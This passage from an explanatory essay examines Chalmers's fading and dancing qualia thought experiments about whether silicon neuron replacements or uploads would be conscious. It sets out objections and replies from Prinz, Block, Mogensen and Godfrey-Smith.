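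Chalmers points out that Kurzweil holds the same pair of views. Kurzweil thinks it takes a "leap of faith" to ascribe consciousness to anyone else, but also that machines that seem conscious will almost certainly be conscious. He considers zombies scientifically irrelevant because nobody could observe the difference. His agreement suggests that the combination isn't peculiar to Chalmers, though it doesn't show that the views are true.

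### From neurons to chips

Chalmers's evidence comes from two thought experiments about *qualia*, the felt qualities of experience, such as the way red looks. In the *fading qualia* argument, he first supposes that his opponents are right, and that a silicon system called Robot has the same fine-grained organization as he does but no experience, because chips are the wrong material. He then imagines a series of systems leading from himself to Robot.

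In the thought experiment, Chalmers begins at 0% silicon, at a basketball game with all his neurons in place. He sees bright red and yellow uniforms, hears the crowd roar and has a throbbing headache. Surgeons replace one neuron with a chip that responds to the same electrical and chemical signals in the same way. Next they replace a neighboring neuron. The two chips can communicate digitally, so the surgeons remove the equipment that converted signals between them. They continue through larger and larger regions until, at 100%, no neurons are left and the system is a copy of Robot. Every system in the series cheers at the same moments and complains of the same headache.

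If there is vivid experience at 0% and none at 100%, it must either vanish suddenly along the way or fade.

If consciousness vanished when surgeons replaced one particular neuron with a chip, they could switch a whole field of experience on and off by swapping the two. If they replaced the neuron a few molecules at a time, some handful of molecules would determine whether the experience was present. Chalmers thinks a sudden jump like this is very unlikely, because the known fundamental laws contain none and any particular place for it would be arbitrary.

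Suppose experience fades. Somewhere near 50%, a system called Joe is only dimly conscious. Joe sees pale pink where Chalmers sees bright red, hears a distant rumble instead of a roar, and feels only a twinge in his head. But because he has the same organization as Chalmers, he says the uniforms are dazzling and the noise is unbearable. If beliefs depend on how a system functions, he believes it too. Joe is rational and paying attention, yet he is wrong about almost everything he is experiencing.

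Chalmers says we have never come across a conscious being like Joe. Some blind people insist that they can see, but their reasoning, unlike Joe's, is impaired.

Searle imagined a different version of the case, in which you realize that you are going blind and want to cry out, but hear your own voice calmly reporting a red object. Chalmers replies that nothing in the system could support this horrified realization. The remaining neurons are doing exactly what they did before, when they supported thoughts about basketball, and nothing else in the system corresponds to the new thought.

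Chalmers concludes that experience probably doesn't fade, in which case Robot was conscious. He applies the same reasoning to gradual uploading.

### Flipping the switch

The *dancing qualia* argument addresses the possibility that Robot is conscious but might see blue where Chalmers sees red. If Chalmers sees red at 0% and Robot sees blue at 100%, then somewhere in the series there must be two systems that differ in no more than a tenth of their parts but have noticeably different experiences. For simplicity, let one be Chalmers and call the other Bill, who sees blue.

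Surgeons install a copy of Bill's silicon circuit in Chalmers's head as a backup, with a switch. When they flip the switch, the silicon circuit takes over from the matching neurons, and Chalmers becomes almost exactly like Bill. The apple on his desk should then look blue to him. When they flip it back, the apple should look red again. But his organization is the same with either circuit, so he never notices a change, even while staring at the apple.

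The same set-up works if silicon dims experience instead of changing its color. In 1995 Chalmers found dancing qualia even harder to accept than fading qualia, because the change in experience is large and sudden. He added that if the material could affect experience this much, our own experiences might be changing all the time without our noticing, since the molecules in our brains constantly change.

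Schwitzgebel (2010) disagrees in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*. He considers a case in which the front of the brain keeps receiving exactly the same input from the back, and he finds it not at all absurd that introspection would miss a real change in experience. Mogensen (2025) notes in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that Chalmers has also changed his mind and now thinks fading qualia is the stronger of the two arguments.

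### What the arguments establish

Both arguments are about our laws of nature. If they succeed, a silicon copy of a conscious brain would be conscious in our universe, and biologism, the starting point of Brown's 2012 argument, is false. But Chalmers says the arguments are not conclusive. Joe's situation involves no contradiction, so an opponent can accept it despite its strangeness. Chalmers compares this with our uncertainty about other people, since nobody can strictly disprove that only one being is conscious.

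This is part of his answer to Dennett, who wondered why the arguments don't lead Chalmers to give up zombies. Chalmers adds that they wouldn't do so even if fading and dancing qualia *were* contradictory. The arguments would then show that if either a brain or its silicon copy is conscious, the other is too, but not that anyone could work out from the physical facts alone that the brain is conscious.

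Chalmers uses the term *epistemic gap* for the distance between knowing the physical facts and knowing the facts about experience. The arguments imply that this gap is the same size for chips as for neurons, even if, as Dennett thinks, there is no gap for neurons at all. Chalmers sums this up as "epistemic gap in, epistemic gap out". So the arguments can't persuade a believer in zombies to become a physicalist, but such a believer has no special reason to reject them.

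### "Of course it says that"

People who think that biology matters to consciousness have other reasons to doubt that uploads would be conscious. In *The Singularity, Again*, Brown describes an objection from Prinz, who, like Block, holds this view. Uploaded people would say they were conscious, but a functional duplicate of a conscious person would say this whether or not it was conscious. Prinz therefore thought that taking its word begged the question, and he concluded that we could never know whether uploads were conscious. Chalmers seemed to think that we should take such reports at face value unless we have a specific reason to doubt them.

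Prinz is right that we can't use the reports to determine which hypothesis is true, because we would hear the same words either way. But the fading qualia argument depends on the claim that a *conscious*, rational being like Joe wouldn't be so badly wrong about his own experience, not on believing what Robot says.

But a related objection to that claim is that all the evidence for it comes from creatures with biological brains. As Mogensen reports, Block argues that Joe could reasonably count as malfunctioning, since the processes he uses to examine his experience are misfiring. Chalmers says Joe is healthy because he functions just as the original did. Block replies that this assumes health depends only on function, which is part of what is in dispute.

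### A free trial

Brown hoped the free trial he proposed at the seminar could provide better evidence, since people might come back from it remembering that they had been conscious. Those memories might be false, but so might your memory of having been conscious five minutes ago, and you don't stop trusting it just because a skeptic could question it.

Prinz thought that this still wouldn't be enough, because the system would have changed so drastically in the meantime. He compared the returning uploaders to dreamers as Dennett describes them. According to Dennett, we don't have experiences while we dream, but wake up with beliefs about experiences that never took place.

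The trial also has the same weakness as the uploads' reports. A functional duplicate would store the same information whether or not it felt anything, so the returning person would "remember" a conscious afternoon either way. The comparison with five minutes ago doesn't remove this problem, because you have no particular reason to think you were unconscious then, whereas someone who accepts biologism has a reason to think the upload was unconscious.

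Brown then suggested making the comparison during the trial. While uploaded, you would attend to an experience and ask yourself whether it was the same as before. He granted that a zombie would also claim to be doing this, but said that if you were conscious, you would know it. That seems right, but once you returned, you would have only your memory of the comparison, and Prinz could raise his doubt again.

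### Could Joe be a borderline case?

Mogensen, a philosopher at Oxford, offers defenders of biology a way to resist the fading qualia argument without saying Joe is wrong about his experience. Suppose an experience *is* a certain pattern of activity across the whole brain. As chips replace neurons, the pattern stays the same, but it becomes less and less clear that it is a pattern of *brain* activity, because there is no exact number of chips at which a brain stops being a brain.

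Mogensen compares this to a bronze statue of Aristotle that its admirers replace with gold, one tiny piece at a time. At some stage there is no fact about whether it is still a bronze of Aristotle, but it never becomes a bronze of anybody else. Similarly, there may be no fact about whether Joe has the original vivid experience, although he definitely doesn't have a pale one. Joe is then a borderline case of a conscious being, and no one in the series is definitely conscious and sees pink while insisting that they see red.

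Some philosophers think that vague words have exact boundaries that we can't discover. On that view, replacing one particular neuron would turn a brain into something else, and vivid experience would vanish all at once. Mogensen argues that this sudden loss is less strange than Chalmers suggests. If you write a sentence about someone's bright yellow socks over and over, pressing more lightly each time, the writing gets fainter, but the socks it describes stay just as bright until there is no sentence left.

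Mogensen also discusses a mathematical defense of sudden disappearance by Sebastián and Martínez. They let *H* stand for the vividness of experience and *L* for the number of active neurons, and suppose that *H* changes according to the equation d*H*/d*t* = *LH* + *H*³ − *H*⁵. When *L* falls below a threshold, the only stable value left for *H* is zero, so experience collapses. Mogensen objects that they give no reason to think experience follows this equation. Also, *H* would still pass through every intermediate value as it fell, which looks more like fading than vanishing.

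Mogensen's reply needs a further assumption to handle the case where the surgeons replace all the neurons for vision first. We might expect Joe to keep his hearing and his headache but lose his sight without noticing, and then Chalmers's argument would work again. Mogensen rules this out by assuming that the parts of an experience are conscious only because they belong to a conscious whole, so Joe can't lose his sight alone. Chalmers accepts a version of this idea, but he doubts that consciousness can have borderline cases.

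Block could not easily use this reply, because he favors a theory on which activity in one brain region can be enough for visual experience. But Mogensen points out that on such theories, people may have experiences they can't report. Block can therefore reject Chalmers's claim about rational beings directly.

This gives those who think consciousness depends on biology a coherent account of what happens between 0% and 100% replacement, which Chalmers had argued would be hard to find, but it doesn't show that silicon copies would lack experience. In an earlier working-paper version, Mogensen (2024) concluded that we should become less confident that systems made of very different materials can be conscious. That seems fair for anyone whose confidence rests mainly on the fading qualia argument.

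### How perfect does the copy have to be?

The replacement arguments assume that a chip can do exactly what a neuron does. Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Simulation Scenarios and Philosophy*, sees a problem with this assumption. Timing matters in the brain, and a replacement part might respond a millisecond late. He says there is no good answer to how accurate the timing must be for a copy to count as "perfect". Copies can only be more or less similar to the original, and even a tiny difference in the brain may make a tiny difference to experience.

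Godfrey-Smith suspects that experience depends partly on slow electrical rhythms across large parts of the brain, produced by ions moving through cell membranes. These rhythms make individual neurons more or less likely to fire, and the firing also affects the rhythms. If he is right, replacing neurons would change a person's behavior, at first by a millisecond or a millimeter, and later by much more. We would then have no reason to assume that experience stayed the same.

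He also distinguishes representing a process from having a version of it. A computer could store numbers for the strength of the rhythms at each point and update them very quickly, but he doesn't think this would be enough. The machine would need parts that actually affected one another in the right way.

In *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously*, Chalmers (2024) answers that a simulation needn't be perfect. Brains are noisy, and any neuron could easily have fired a tiny fraction of a second later than it did. A simulation therefore only needs to keep its errors within that noise to behave as a human being *might* have behaved. He also denies that a computer merely represents the rhythms. Its parts really affect one another, and at some level of abstraction they can oscillate in the same pattern as neurons. He thinks the real disagreement is about which level matters for consciousness.

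In his rejoinder, *Simulation Scenarios* (2024), Godfrey-Smith says that this misunderstands his argument. He was criticizing Chalmers's use of perfect copies as a premise in arguing that simulated brains would be conscious. He never claimed that living in a simulation would require a perfect copy of anyone.

The weaker premise may still be enough for the fading qualia argument, but the argument then depends on facts about brains. If the copy is perfect, Joe by definition won't report any fading. With an approximate copy, that follows only if the small errors stay small as the number of chips grows. If they add up and the person's behavior changes, the result isn't a functional duplicate, and organizational invariance doesn't imply that it is conscious.

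Chalmers suspects that surgeons will be able to replace neurons in this way, perhaps within decades, and that we will then have real evidence. If patients' behavior broke down, or they began to complain that colors were fading, that would support Godfrey-Smith. If they behaved normally and reported no change, Godfrey-Smith's prediction about behavior would be wrong, but Prinz could still say that we should have expected those reports whether or not the patients' experience had changed. For now, Chalmers allows that biological views are serious possibilities, and Godfrey-Smith puts the probability that a simulation could have roughly humanlike experience at 10%.
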